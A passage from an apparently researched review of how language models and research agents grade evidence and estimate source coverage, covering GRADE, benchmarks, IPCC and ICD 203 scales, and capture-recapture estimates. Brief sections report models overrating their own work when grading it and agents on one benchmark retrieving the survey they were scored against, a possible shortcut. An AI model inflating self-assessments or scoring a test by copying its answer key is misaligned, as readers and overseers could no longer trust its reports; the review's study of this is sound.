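| US Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The panel's findings, converted to high, moderate or low |
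| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter grades, converted to all four levels |

Each model received a claim and had to answer with one of the four levels. Median accuracy was 22%, both without examples and with eight examples in the prompt, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models' grades had almost no correlation with the assigned ones. Without examples, six models gave no usable answers because they either didn't follow the format or nearly always gave the same grade.

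Tayebi Arasteh then tried to predict each claim's grade from the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. He fitted a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the claim. Its median accuracy on 3,093 new claims was 47%, more than twice that of the grades the models stated.

This comparison makes the readout look better than it should. Of the 3,093 claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%. The readout had also learned how this collection assigned its grades from more than 14,000 labelled claims, while the prompted models had seen at most eight examples. A fairer measure is the AUROC, which works like the C index, with random guessing scoring 0.50. The median readout scored 0.72, so the activations contained some information about the grades.

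Further tests suggest that this information was mostly about vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the claims scored 0.79, higher than any model's readout. Adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse, and no model's activations improved them. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the readout on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the score fell to 0.52, about chance. The smallest model produced the best readout, which would be surprising if the activations reflected medical understanding.

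He also checked whether the readout was detecting truth instead of grade. On a set of claims whose grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that tracked grade predicted truth no better than chance. This result is tentative because the set retained only two of the four grades. Pushing the activations along the grade direction while a model was writing changed its stated certainty no more than a random push did. A readout that flagged claims as weakly supported had a median AUROC of 0.69. Tayebi Arasteh suggests using such a check on clinical models, although he notes that an ordinary text classifier would do about as well.

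The study's main limitation is that the models saw only the claims, not the evidence. A doctor shown only the sentence "the drug reduced pain at six weeks" couldn't grade it either. About 96% of the grades came from an automatic score for a single trial, not from anyone's assessment of a body of evidence. More than three quarters of the claims graded high were practices that later trials overturned, so a model that knew about the reversal and answered "low" was marked wrong. Tayebi Arasteh also tested no frontier models. His results are a good reason not to ask a small model to grade claims from their wording, but they are little evidence of how well a leading model grades after reading the studies.

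### Reaching the conclusion of a review

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) did give models the studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, such as whether strokes are more or less common with a device than with drugs. The model receives the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind the review's conclusion and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

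The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. In the version of the paper published at ICLR in 2026, Polzak and colleagues also gave three clinicians 20 questions each with the same material. The clinicians averaged 72% and took about 10 minutes per question. The best model's score was much closer to the clinicians' average than to a perfect score, but 60 human answers are too few to measure the difference between the model and the clinicians precisely.

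The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They were also more accurate when the reviewers had graded the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism towards weak studies. In one of their examples, a small trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue, but the Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference.

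In another example, a trial in schools compared daily covid-19 tests with isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. GRADE treats the missing results as a risk of bias and the wide interval as imprecision. These were the two most common reasons for lowering a rating in the data used to develop EvidenceGRADEr.

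These examples are stronger evidence of poor scepticism than the averages. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 had also decided which studies agreed, by answering each question from one study at a time, and questions it found easy with one study would also be easy with all of them. The link with certainty has a similar problem, because the right answer to questions with weak evidence is more often "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

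Polzak and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which asked the models for each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score dropped by nearly 20 points. The prompt used a ranking of study designs, so it may have drawn the models' attention to each study's type instead of its particular defects, as Stegenga would have predicted.

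Most of these models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) included GPT-5 and found that accuracy was highest, at 90%, on structured guideline recommendations and lower on questions from narrative guidelines and systematic reviews. Newer models may have closed some of the gap, but a high score on questions with a settled answer wouldn't show that they had.

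### Repeatable grades can still be wrong

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same evidence the same grade twice, and accurate if the grade is right. In the study by Rose and colleagues, the kappa between GPT-4o's first and second attempts at rating was 0.62, but the kappa between GPT-4o and the reviewers was only 0.22.

In 2026, Wang, Murad and Rajjo found a larger gap when they tested Claude, Gemini and GPT on 171 non-randomised studies with ROBINS-I. Claude repeated its ratings in 80–98% of cases, depending on the domain, but matched the human reviewers in only 14–69%. Gemini matched the overall human rating most often, in 40% of cases. Human inconsistency is a weaker explanation for the disagreement here than it is for RoB 2, because the researchers included only studies on which two human teams had agreed.

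Running a model several times and taking the most common answer makes it more repeatable, but can also make it less accurate. Suppose a model wrongly rates a trial as high risk in 80% of runs and correctly rates it as low risk in the other 20%. Two single runs agree 68% of the time. Two majority votes, each over five runs, agree 89% of the time, but the share of correct answers falls from 20% to 6%. Mustafa and colleagues got more reliable grades by averaging several people, whose errors partly cancelled out, but running one model five times is closer to asking the same person five times.

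The studies in this section also treat the reviewers' ratings or conclusions as correct. A model that disagreed with reviewers could in principle be better at predicting which findings will last. Testing this would require repeating the experiment of Gartlehner and colleagues with a model grading the early trials, then checking its grades against later trials. The later trials would have to be published after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model might base its grades on results in its training data.

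### An agent grading its own report

The most convenient grader for a research agent's report is the agent itself, which has already found and read the sources, but it may be too generous. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This finding is about the quality of work rather than the strength of evidence, but an agent that overrates its reports may well overrate the support for their claims.

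Even an impartial agent grading its own report would miss the same things it missed when writing it. If its search missed the studies that contradict a claim, it won't find them by rereading its notes. If a summary left out a qualification, a grader that works from the summary can't restore it. Rasheed and colleagues make the same point about AI reviewers.

A grader's verdict also depends on its instructions. In the Emu3 example, a grader told only to check the claim's citation will accept the claim, while one told to search the cited paper for contrary results will find the lower GenEval score.

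Developers can reduce these problems by using a separate run to grade the evidence, preferably with a different company's model. The grader would receive the claim and the full sources but not the report's argument. It would answer narrow questions, such as how many independent studies tested the claim, who paid for them and whether any source contradicts it. Fixed rules would then turn the answers into a rating. Marques-Cruz and colleagues found high agreement on this kind of question, and readers could check each answer. People would still need to check the grader's work, since a person agreed with only 62% of the flags from a separate judge used by Singha Roy and colleagues.

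Developers can also measure how much an agent favours its own claims. They could have people grade claims from the agent's reports and from other reports, then ask the agent to grade the same claims without telling it their source. If the agent gives its own claims higher grades than other claims that people graded equally, developers would know roughly how far to discount its self-assessments.

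## Applying GRADE to claims that are not about treatments

GRADE's developers designed it to rate claims about the effects of treatments, but agents' reports contain many other kinds of claim. A report on a company might include its revenue, an account of a merger, a quotation from a regulator and a forecast of next year's sales. A flaw in the evidence that undermines one of these claims may be irrelevant to another, so an agent has to identify the kind of claim before grading it.

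### Six kinds of claim

The table gives one example of each kind of claim and shows whether and how GRADE's five domains for lowering a rating apply to it. "Changes" means that the domain still matters but reviewers must answer a different question to judge it. ICD 203 is the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, and Sylvania and Freedonia are invented countries.

| Claim | Risk of bias | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Imprecision | Publication bias |
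|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an intervention: the drug reduces hospital admissions | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Descriptive figure: GPT-5's deep research reports average 142 statements | Changes | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Past event: GRADE began in 2000 | Changes | Changes | Applies | Lapses | Changes |
| Statement: ICD 203 uses the word "remote" | Changes | Lapses | Changes | Lapses | Lapses |
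| Forecast: Sylvania will invade Freedonia tomorrow | Changes | Applies | Changes | Changes | Applies |
| Mathematical result: a hidden factor can fully explain a risk ratio of 5 only if it is at least five times as common in the exposed group | Changes | Lapses | Changes | Lapses | Lapses |

GRADE needs the fewest changes when applied to descriptive figures. The average of 142 statements involves no treatment, so confounding doesn't arise, and the risk of bias depends on how the statements were counted. GPT-5 split the reports into statements, and another method might have produced many more or far fewer. The other domains work much as they do in medicine. The figure comes from a sample of questions, so it has a margin of error, and it describes a product from August 2025, so it is indirect evidence about today's version. Companies are also more likely to publish flattering figures than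 unflattering ones.

When a claim is about a past event, risk of bias is the risk that a witness's account is distorted. For example, the date of GRADE's founding comes from its developers, who were there but might have simplified the story. Agreement between sources counts only if they are independent, so ten web pages that copied the date from the handbook are no better than the handbook alone. Publication bias becomes the risk that relevant records are missing. Imprecision in GRADE's sense does not apply because there is no sample, although a source may still be vague about the date.

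The original document settles a claim about what a person or organization said. The speaker's bias doesn't matter, because the claim is only that they said it, so assessing risk of bias means checking whether the text is authentic. Indirectness is the main danger, because agents often rely on a summary, a paraphrase or a superseded version.

An agent can also easily get a better grade by reporting that someone made a claim instead of making the claim itself. "Emu3 generates better images than SDXL" has weak support, but "Emu3's developers report that it generates better images than SDXL" is nearly certain. Many readers will conclude the same thing from both. If a reader is likely to rely on the reported claim, the agent should grade that claim as well as the fact that someone made it.

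All evidence for a forecast is indirect, because the event hasn't happened. An analyst forecasting an invasion has to reason from troop movements and earlier invasions, and judge how closely those cases resemble this one. Risk of bias covers the forecaster's incentives and track record. Publication bias applies fully, since people remember successful forecasts and forget failed ones. Imprecision is the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. Even excellent evidence may justify a probability of only 50%, so a forecast needs separate ratings for how likely the event is and how good the evidence is.

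A single correct proof or counterexample settles a mathematical claim, so the number of sources hardly matters. The remaining risk of bias is an error in the proof, which proof-checking software can rule out. The agent must still check that the theorem matches the claim it is making. For example, Cornfield's result about hidden factors applies to a factor that explains the whole association, so it does not support a claim about a factor that explains only part of it.

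### Findings from interviews and observation

GRADE-CERQual adapts GRADE to reviews of qualitative research, which studies people's experiences and views. A subgroup of the GRADE Working Group developed it. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, define its four components:

- **Methodological limitations** are concerns about the design or conduct of the studies.
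- **Coherence** is how clear and convincing the fit is between the data and the finding.
- **Adequacy** is how rich and how plentiful the data are.
- **Relevance** is how well the evidence applies to the people and setting in the review's question.

Methodological limitations and relevance correspond closely to risk of bias and indirectness. Adequacy replaces imprecision and doesn't require a confidence interval. Coherence replaces inconsistency but works differently, because qualitative studies can legitimately find that people differ. In one example, some parents wanted more information about childhood vaccination and others wanted less. The improved finding adds that parents who accepted vaccination typically wanted less information, while those who questioned it wanted more. An agent facing conflicting sources could likewise look for a claim that explains the conflict before lowering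 its rating.

GRADE-CERQual does not yet have a counterpart to GRADE's publication bias domain. According to *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis*, the first version had two components, the next had four, and a fifth, for dissemination bias, was still in development.

In the second paper of the series, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) explain how to reach an overall rating. Every finding starts at high confidence, whatever the study design. A serious concern about one component usually lowers the rating by at least one level, and several smaller concerns can together lower it by one level. The components have equal weight because there is no evidence that they should be weighted differently. They advise against numerical scores, which could look more precise than the judgements behind them.

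Two findings about how women are treated during childbirth show how this works. Fifteen studies from ten countries reported that health workers used physical force. The studies had moderate methodological limitations, but the data were rich and fitted the finding well, so confidence was high. Only two studies, from Tanzania and Brazil, reported physical restraint, and their data were thin, so confidence was very low. Lewin and colleagues warn that thin data don't mean that something is uncommon or unlikely, since researchers may not have studied it. A confidence label on an agent's claim needs the same warning, because readers could easily take "very low" to mean "probably false".

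CERQual shows that GRADE's method can work without effect sizes or a hierarchy of study designs. But CERQual's developers intend it only for well-conducted reviews, and they recommend that at least two members of the review team discuss each rating. An agent that has run a few web searches and grades its own work meets neither condition.

### Three adaptations from 2026

Claims about which AI system performs better resemble claims about treatments, because choosing one system over another is a kind of intervention. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) applied GRADE's domains to such claims in a review of 2,289 studies of routing, which is how an AI system chooses the component, model or agent that will handle an input. The reviewers had to adapt the domains somewhat. Indirectness, for example, covered studies that compared a method only with baselines the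 researchers had chosen themselves. The reviewers could not draw funnel plots without effect sizes, so they looked for publication bias by comparing preprints with papers from named journals and conferences. The journal and conference papers reported better quality more often than the preprints (78.8% against 73.5%).

Every performance comparison was rated low or very low. The only moderate rating went to the descriptive finding that most systems pick particular components instead of blending them. The low ratings look reasonable. Of the 2,184 studies with an empirical comparison, 38% had a high risk of bias, and only 25% reported repeated runs or margins of error. Among those that used pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the test questions had appeared in the training data. But if nearly every comparison in a field is rated low or very low, the ratings do little to help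 a reader decide which ones to rely on.

The paper also describes its starting level in two ways. In the methods section, comparisons start at low, but in the caption of the ratings table, everything starts at high and drops a level for each serious concern. The published ratings fit the caption. The best-supported comparison is rated low and has two such concerns, risk of bias and indirectness. If it had started at low, it would have ended at very low.

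Mai and colleagues had to build their own risk-of-bias tool because none existed for machine-learning papers. The tool's overall judgement leaves out the two most common problems, which concern repeated runs and contaminated test data. In a pilot on 48 papers, the raters' overall judgements agreed with a kappa of 0.66. The results section attributes these judgements to "two independent reviewers", but the methods section calls them "independent automated evaluations". If the raters were language models, the kappa may show only that the tool gives repeatable answers. The paper does not report how well the raters agreed on the certainty ratings.

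*A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, September 2026) defines its levels by what would make a curator stop accepting a piece of evidence.

| Level | What the curator does |
|---|---|
| Very high | Accepts it even if other evidence contradicts it, and reconsiders only for a stronger opposing argument |
| High | Accepts it unless evidence of comparable strength contradicts it |
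| Medium | Accepts it only with support from an independent source or a different type of evidence |
| Low | Does not rely on it until someone replicates it independently |

Readers can use these definitions to decide what to do when they find a conflicting source, which they can't do with a label like "moderate certainty". Developers could also test the labels by counting how often later evidence overturned claims at each level. However, a curator has to judge whether the opposing evidence is of "comparable strength", which requires another rating. The scale also covers single pieces of evidence, while GRADE rates whole bodies of evidence.

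The model also has curators fill in some fields only when they apply, which suits agents well. A study of a gene in humans needs an entry for how the condition is inherited, but a test-tube experiment may not. An agent could similarly identify the kind of claim and then skip the domains that don't apply to it.

The pilot covered only 28 pieces of evidence from six papers, and Bouzinier and Etin make no claim about agreement between annotators. An AI assistant drafted nine of the 28 entries. The human reviewer rejected none but edited five, mostly to correct the classification and credibility rating rather than the facts. This fits the earlier finding that models handle factual questions better than judgements about the strength of evidence.

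*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, August 2026), a monograph on AI agents that write software, sorts evidence into four groups. Strong evidence is a controlled comparison or similarly specific measurement of the exact claim. Directional evidence supports a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not its size or the full recommendation. A recommendation does not become strong because several directional sources agree. Corroborating evidence consists of case reports and practitioners' accounts. Null or conflicting evidence consists of results that failed to show the expected effect or that limit another claim.

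Research agents could copy two practices from the monograph. Reports of the same incident share an "independence key", so five blog posts about one outage count once. Jarmak also states that she did not search the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore or Scopus.

Jarmak assigned the final labels alone, with automated checks for errors. She later re-examined 12 of them and lowered six. She mostly chose cases where a strong label rested on a single source, so this is not an error rate for the whole collection. She acknowledges that her grades lack the independent labels that the book recommends for calibrating graders. She has published a sample of 20 practices with her labels hidden so that others can test her grades, but she has not yet published any outside grader's results. None of the three adaptations therefore shows that independent graders would assign the same levels.

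### The IPCC's evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to grade findings from physics, ecology and economics in the same report. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives lead authors a common language for this. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, but no formula converts the two ratings into a level. Lead authors can also give a likelihood, such as "very likely", if they can quantify the uncertainty.

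The IPCC counts mechanistic understanding and theory as evidence, along with data, models and expert judgement. GRADE does not explicitly include mechanisms, so the trial of retroactive prayer could get a good rating. Authors using the IPCC's scale could point out that established physics contradicts the result.

Stating evidence and agreement separately also shows readers how much evidence there is and whether people agree on it, which a single level hides. "Limited evidence, high agreement" means that few people have looked but nobody disagrees, while "robust evidence, low agreement" means that people disagree despite plenty of evidence. The Emu3 claim would have limited evidence and low agreement. However, agents can easily overstate agreement, because many web pages may repeat a single press release. IPCC authors usually know the literature well enough to notice such repetition.

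The system has also proved hard to apply consistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes that the system has not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its three scales are unclear. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter, counts two scales rather than three because it treats evidence and agreement as part of confidence.

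### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

Intelligence analysts often write about events that may never happen, so they need to separate the probability of an event from the quality of their evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, explains how to do this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

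The directive divides likelihood into seven bands, each with two permitted terms. They run from "almost no chance" or "remote" (1–5%), through "likely" or "probable" (55–80%), to "almost certain" or "nearly certain" (95–99%). Confidence concerns the basis of the judgement, including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them.

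This is close to Keynes's distinction between probability and weight, and ICD 203 lets an analyst report both.

The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper that draws on information up to April 2019, shows why the distinction between likelihood and confidence is difficult to use: the two are "separate but not separable". An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. An agent that rates both likelihood and confidence could check for such contradictory pairs.

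ICD 203 never defined its confidence levels, which is the larger problem. Most agencies agreed on high, moderate and low, but they used different criteria. All of them emphasised the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products appeared to default to "moderate". The directive, as amended in 2022, still does not define the levels. Research agents could also default to "moderate" if their developers name the levels without giving criteria for them.

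A case from a project on AI-assisted writing shows how these labels can fail. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Assessment* (2026) checks a description of ICD 203 and rates it "Likely (55-80%)", with high confidence. It wrongly states that "remote" is not an ICD 203 term, although the word appears in the directive's scale. The assessment relied on another ODNI web page and several secondary sources, which it described as converging. A probability was also the wrong kind of answer, because the directive either contains the word or doesn't. Checking each term against the original text would have settled the matter.

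### From GRADE's domains to the three ratings

GRADE reviewers normally start from a systematic search, so GRADE has no domain for how much of the evidence they found. Mai and colleagues searched six databases, screened 13,884 records and reported that they could not obtain 140 papers. An average GPT-5 deep research report has 18 sources and no comparable record of what the agent missed. Without such a record, an agent that reports no inconsistency may not have found the conflicting studies. Source coverage therefore has to measure how much of the relevant evidence the agent found.

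GRADE has no separate domain for freshness either. When the omicron variants made the covid-19 antibody trials out of date, the guideline panel treated this as indirectness. That approach works if reviewers know that conditions have changed, and it rightly doesn't penalise an old trial of a drug that still works the same way. But prices, laws and software versions change so often that an agent has to check whether its evidence is still current. ODNI's ICD 203 does list "age and continued currency of information" among the factors that affect source quality.

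GRADE also considers inconsistency and imprecision, which none of the three ratings directly measures. Ten recent, reliable studies that contradict each other could therefore get the highest ratings for coverage, freshness and reliability. The agent would need to report disagreement and margins of error separately, as the IPCC does with agreement.

| Part of GRADE | Source coverage | Freshness | Source reliability |
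|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic search (assumed, not rated) | Main match, but the agent has to estimate what it missed | Shows how recent the search is, not whether the evidence still holds | No match |
| Risk of bias | No match | No match | Main match |
| Inconsistency | Shows up only if the agent finds the conflicting sources | Conflict may reflect a change over time | No match |
| Indirectness | No match | Partial match, when conditions have changed since the study | Partial match, when a source is reliable on a different question |
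| Imprecision | No match, though missing studies can make an estimate less precise | No match | No match |
| Publication bias | Partial match, for evidence that no search can find | No match | Partial match, when a source chooses which results to publish |

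## Source coverage

For a given claim, source coverage is a fraction:

coverage = relevant sources found and used / all relevant sources that exist

Source coverage is nearly the same quantity that librarians call sensitivity and computer scientists call recall. The agent can count the numerator, the relevant sources it found, but nobody can count the denominator, all the relevant sources that exist, because a complete list would require a perfect search. Researchers usually substitute a list they trust. *LOCATE*, a study of search methods for continually updated reviews, defines sensitivity in terms of all the relevant studies that exist, but in practice counts those in a reference standard.

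The number of citations in a report is a poor measure of its coverage. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked deep research agents to write about the topics of 100 published surveys, which cited 153 papers on average. Gemini's reports cited about three times as many sources as OpenAI's (32 each, compared with 10) but included a similar share of the surveys' references (3.6%, compared with 3.3%).

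Coverage also differs from how much evidence exists. In the childbirth review, only two studies reported physical restraint, so an agent that found both would have full coverage of very little evidence. An agent that found 20 of 400 studies of a popular drug would have ten times as many studies but only 5% coverage. Further searching would probably help the second agent's reader but not the first's.

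An agent can also find a paper and then leave it out of its top results. On *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspired later research, a search tool's top 100 results contained 70% of the target papers. Tool-calling agents kept only 57% of those in their own top results, and deep research agents kept 48%.

The total also depends on how the claim is worded. Trials that measured only deaths are irrelevant to the claim that a drug reduces hospital admissions, but they count towards the claim that it "works". The agent therefore has to settle the wording of the claim and a rule for what is relevant before it estimates the total.

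### Estimating an unknown total

The simplest method is to check the search against a known list, such as the references of a good review. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) did this with the reference lists of the two closest earlier surveys and covered 95% of the relevant papers in them (95% confidence interval 88% to 98%). It describes this figure as relative recall, not a share of all relevant literature.

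Papers' reference lists are a flawed standard for judging source coverage. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, had a language model rate the references of 250 computer science papers. It rated 51% of the references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the papers picked by the best automatic rankings. The reference lists were also about 2.5 times as likely as those rankings to include work by a paper's own authors or their direct collaborators. Some low-rated references were included for good reasons, such as crediting software, but an agent shouldn't lose marks for leaving them out of a report.

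The agent may also find the reference list. In *TaxoBench* (2026), by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, another test based on published surveys, agents retrieved the survey they were being tested against in 119 of 504 runs. An agent that copied the survey's references would score well without searching well. Also, most questions people ask research agents have no such list.

Another method is to keep searching until queries return nothing new. This needs no list, but queries can also stop returning new papers when the search tool fails to find relevant ones that remain. On *ScholarCatalyst*, an agent's first search returned about two thirds of the target papers it ever saw, and later searches added few. An agent using this method might reasonably have stopped there, even though about half of the target papers did not appear in any search during the run.

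The third method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the idea to literature searches. If one search finds M relevant papers, another finds n, and m papers appear in both, the estimated total is:

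N = M × n / m

Suppose two independent searches find 40 and 30 relevant papers, with 20 in common. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40 papers, which suggests that it finds about half of all relevant papers. Its 30 papers should then be about half the total, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different papers, so their estimated coverage is 50/60, or 83%.

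The estimate is rough because there are so few papers. Spoor and colleagues recommend a version for small samples, N = (M + 1)(n + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 59.5 here. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 50 to 70 papers, so coverage could be from about 72% to 100%, even if the two searches are independent.

### Searches with the same blind spots

Two searches are independent if a paper found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Real searches rarely meet this condition, because some papers are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the 60 papers in the example all have clear titles and appear in the main databases, but there are another 40 relevant papers that neither search could reach. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimated coverage 83%, but the searches would have found only 50 of the 100 relevant papers.

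Estimating coverage from two runs of the same agent can overstate it. If each run finds 40 papers and 38 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 38, or about 42. Together the runs found 42 different papers, so coverage looks almost perfect however many papers both missed.

Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, give an example from trauma care. They searched MEDLINE and Embase, two large medical databases, found 174 articles worth reading in full, and estimated a total of 186 (95% confidence interval 180 to 194). When they added CINAHL, a nursing and allied health database, the number found rose to 186 and the estimated total to 236 (211 to 284). The first interval lies entirely below the second, probably because MEDLINE and Embase overlap so heavily. The estimate also depends on the statistical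 model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

Mistakes about relevance push the estimate in the opposite direction. If five of the ten papers that only the second search found are irrelevant, the estimated total drops from 60 to 40 × 25 / 20 = 50, and coverage rises from 83% to 90%. An agent that accepts loosely related papers may therefore underestimate its coverage, while one that repeats similar searches overestimates it, and these errors won't reliably cancel out.

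Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if the searches tend to find the same papers, their overlap gives an upper limit on coverage. In the example, 83% would then be the highest plausible coverage (ignoring chance), not the best guess.

Estimating coverage without assumptions about the agents requires checking a random sample of the sources they did not select. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The overlap among the reviewers' picks implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44%. Checking 192 of the other 800 papers would estimate the number missed to within about 50. That margin is tolerable when at least 150 are missing, but useless for a claim with a dozen relevant sources. There is also no complete list of the open web to sample from.

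A research agent can at least vary its searches, for instance by using another database or by following references instead of searching by keyword. Sahu and colleagues found that following references raised recall from below 20% to above 80%. However, reaching that recall took a list of 10,000 candidates per paper, and the best method's top 100 contained only 22% of the references.

### How much agents find

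Tests of recall use different standards. *ReportBench* and *TaxoBench* use the references of published surveys. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic searches and language-model judges to build lists of relevant papers for 1,111 computer science queries. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) uses ten closed collections in which every document has a label, so recall can be calculated exactly. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares its system, otto-SR, with human reviewers.

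| Test | What the agent had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *ReportBench* | References of 100 surveys | OpenAI 3.3%, Gemini 3.6% |
| *TaxoBench* | 3,815 papers cited in 72 surveys | Best of seven agents (o3) 20.9%, best of three newer agents 25.1% |
| *ScholarQuest* | Relevant papers for 1,111 queries | Best search system 35.2% |
| *ScholarQuest*, 317 of these queries | Relevant papers within explicit limits, such as a particular field or task | Best search system 24.2% |
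| *MExAS* | All matching documents in a closed collection | GPT-6.1 Sol 62.8%, GPT-6 Astra 69.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 81.9% |
| otto-SR | Eligible studies among records already retrieved | otto-SR 96.7%, human reviewers 81.7% |

The recall figures on *ReportBench* understate how well the agents searched. A report with ten references can contain at most 6.5% of a list of 153, and Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary measure. Similarly, the newer agents on *TaxoBench* improved their recall mainly by listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones.

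*MExAS* gives the clearest picture of recent models. The agents sorted documents well when they were given 100 per task, half of them relevant, with average F1 scores of about 93–94%. They missed far more relevant documents when they had to search thousands. The two OpenAI models, running in the coding tool Codex, mostly wrote keyword rules and read little of the text. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to full size, recall fell from 80% to 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 84% to 53% for GPT-6 Astra.

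Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among smaller models. Its recall fell only slightly, from 84% to 81%, but it cost the most, at $317. A much weaker model that read every document reached 81% for $29, though with more false positives. High coverage of a closed collection therefore depends partly on spending enough to read every document, but reading everything isn't possible on the web.

The otto-SR result concerns a narrower task, deciding which of 32,357 records from five reviews were eligible after people had done the searching. Its 96.7% doesn't account for papers that those searches missed. Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than those reviews. In the new analyses, which people checked, two results became statistically significant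 and a third lost its significance, so missing studies can change conclusions, and a published review can be an incomplete standard.

None of these averages can be used to label a particular claim. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote database searches for 81 reviews. Average recall was 87%, but 62 searches found every target study and three found none. Labelling each search "87%" would have understated recall for those 62 and greatly overstated it for the three that failed.

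### Evidence out of reach

Some evidence can't be found however well an agent searches. Of the 74 registered antidepressant trials, 51 were published in some form, so a perfect search of the journals would have found 69% of them. Nearly all the unpublished trials were unfavourable. GRADE treats this as publication bias, and capture-recapture can't detect it because no journal search can find an unpublished trial. An agent can check trial registries, but most subjects outside medicine have nothing similar.

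Paywalls are a different problem, because the agent can find a paper but can't read its full text. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) audited two literature reviews that their multi-agent system had carried out. In the review of chatbots in higher education, the system had full text for only 56 of the 100 included studies. Counting the other 44 as covered would overstate coverage for claims that depend on details missing from the abstracts.

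Language and place of publication also affect whether a search finds a source. Heinen, Goossen and colleagues (2024), in *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews*, found 98% of 2,276 reviews by searching two databases and checking references. Of the 44 they missed, 34 were in journals from China. A search that finds nearly all reviews on average could therefore miss many on traditional Chinese medicine. Ewald and colleagues (2022) found that when searches missed references that were in the databases, those references were older than the others and more often lacked an abstract.

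Missing evidence is thus seldom a random sample of all the evidence. Missing a fifth of the papers may do little harm if those papers resemble the rest, but a lot if they are the ones that disagree. The one-sided answers in *DeepTRACE* suggest that the second case can happen. A coverage rating should therefore come with a short statement of what the agent could not search or read.

### When the claim is that nothing exists

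One good source can support the claim that a trial has tested a drug in children, but it normally can't support the claim that no trial has, unless it reports a thorough search of its own. Support for the negative claim comes almost entirely from coverage, meaning that somebody looked in the places where a trial would probably appear and didn't find one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one such trial exists. If the agent's search would find it 80% of the time, and the agent finds nothing, the probability that the trial exists falls to:

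(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

If there is a 50% chance that a relevant trial exists, and the search would find it only 35% of the time, roughly the average for the best search system on *ScholarQuest*, then finding nothing lowers that chance only to 39%. The agent could truthfully report "I found no trial" after this search or a much more thorough one.

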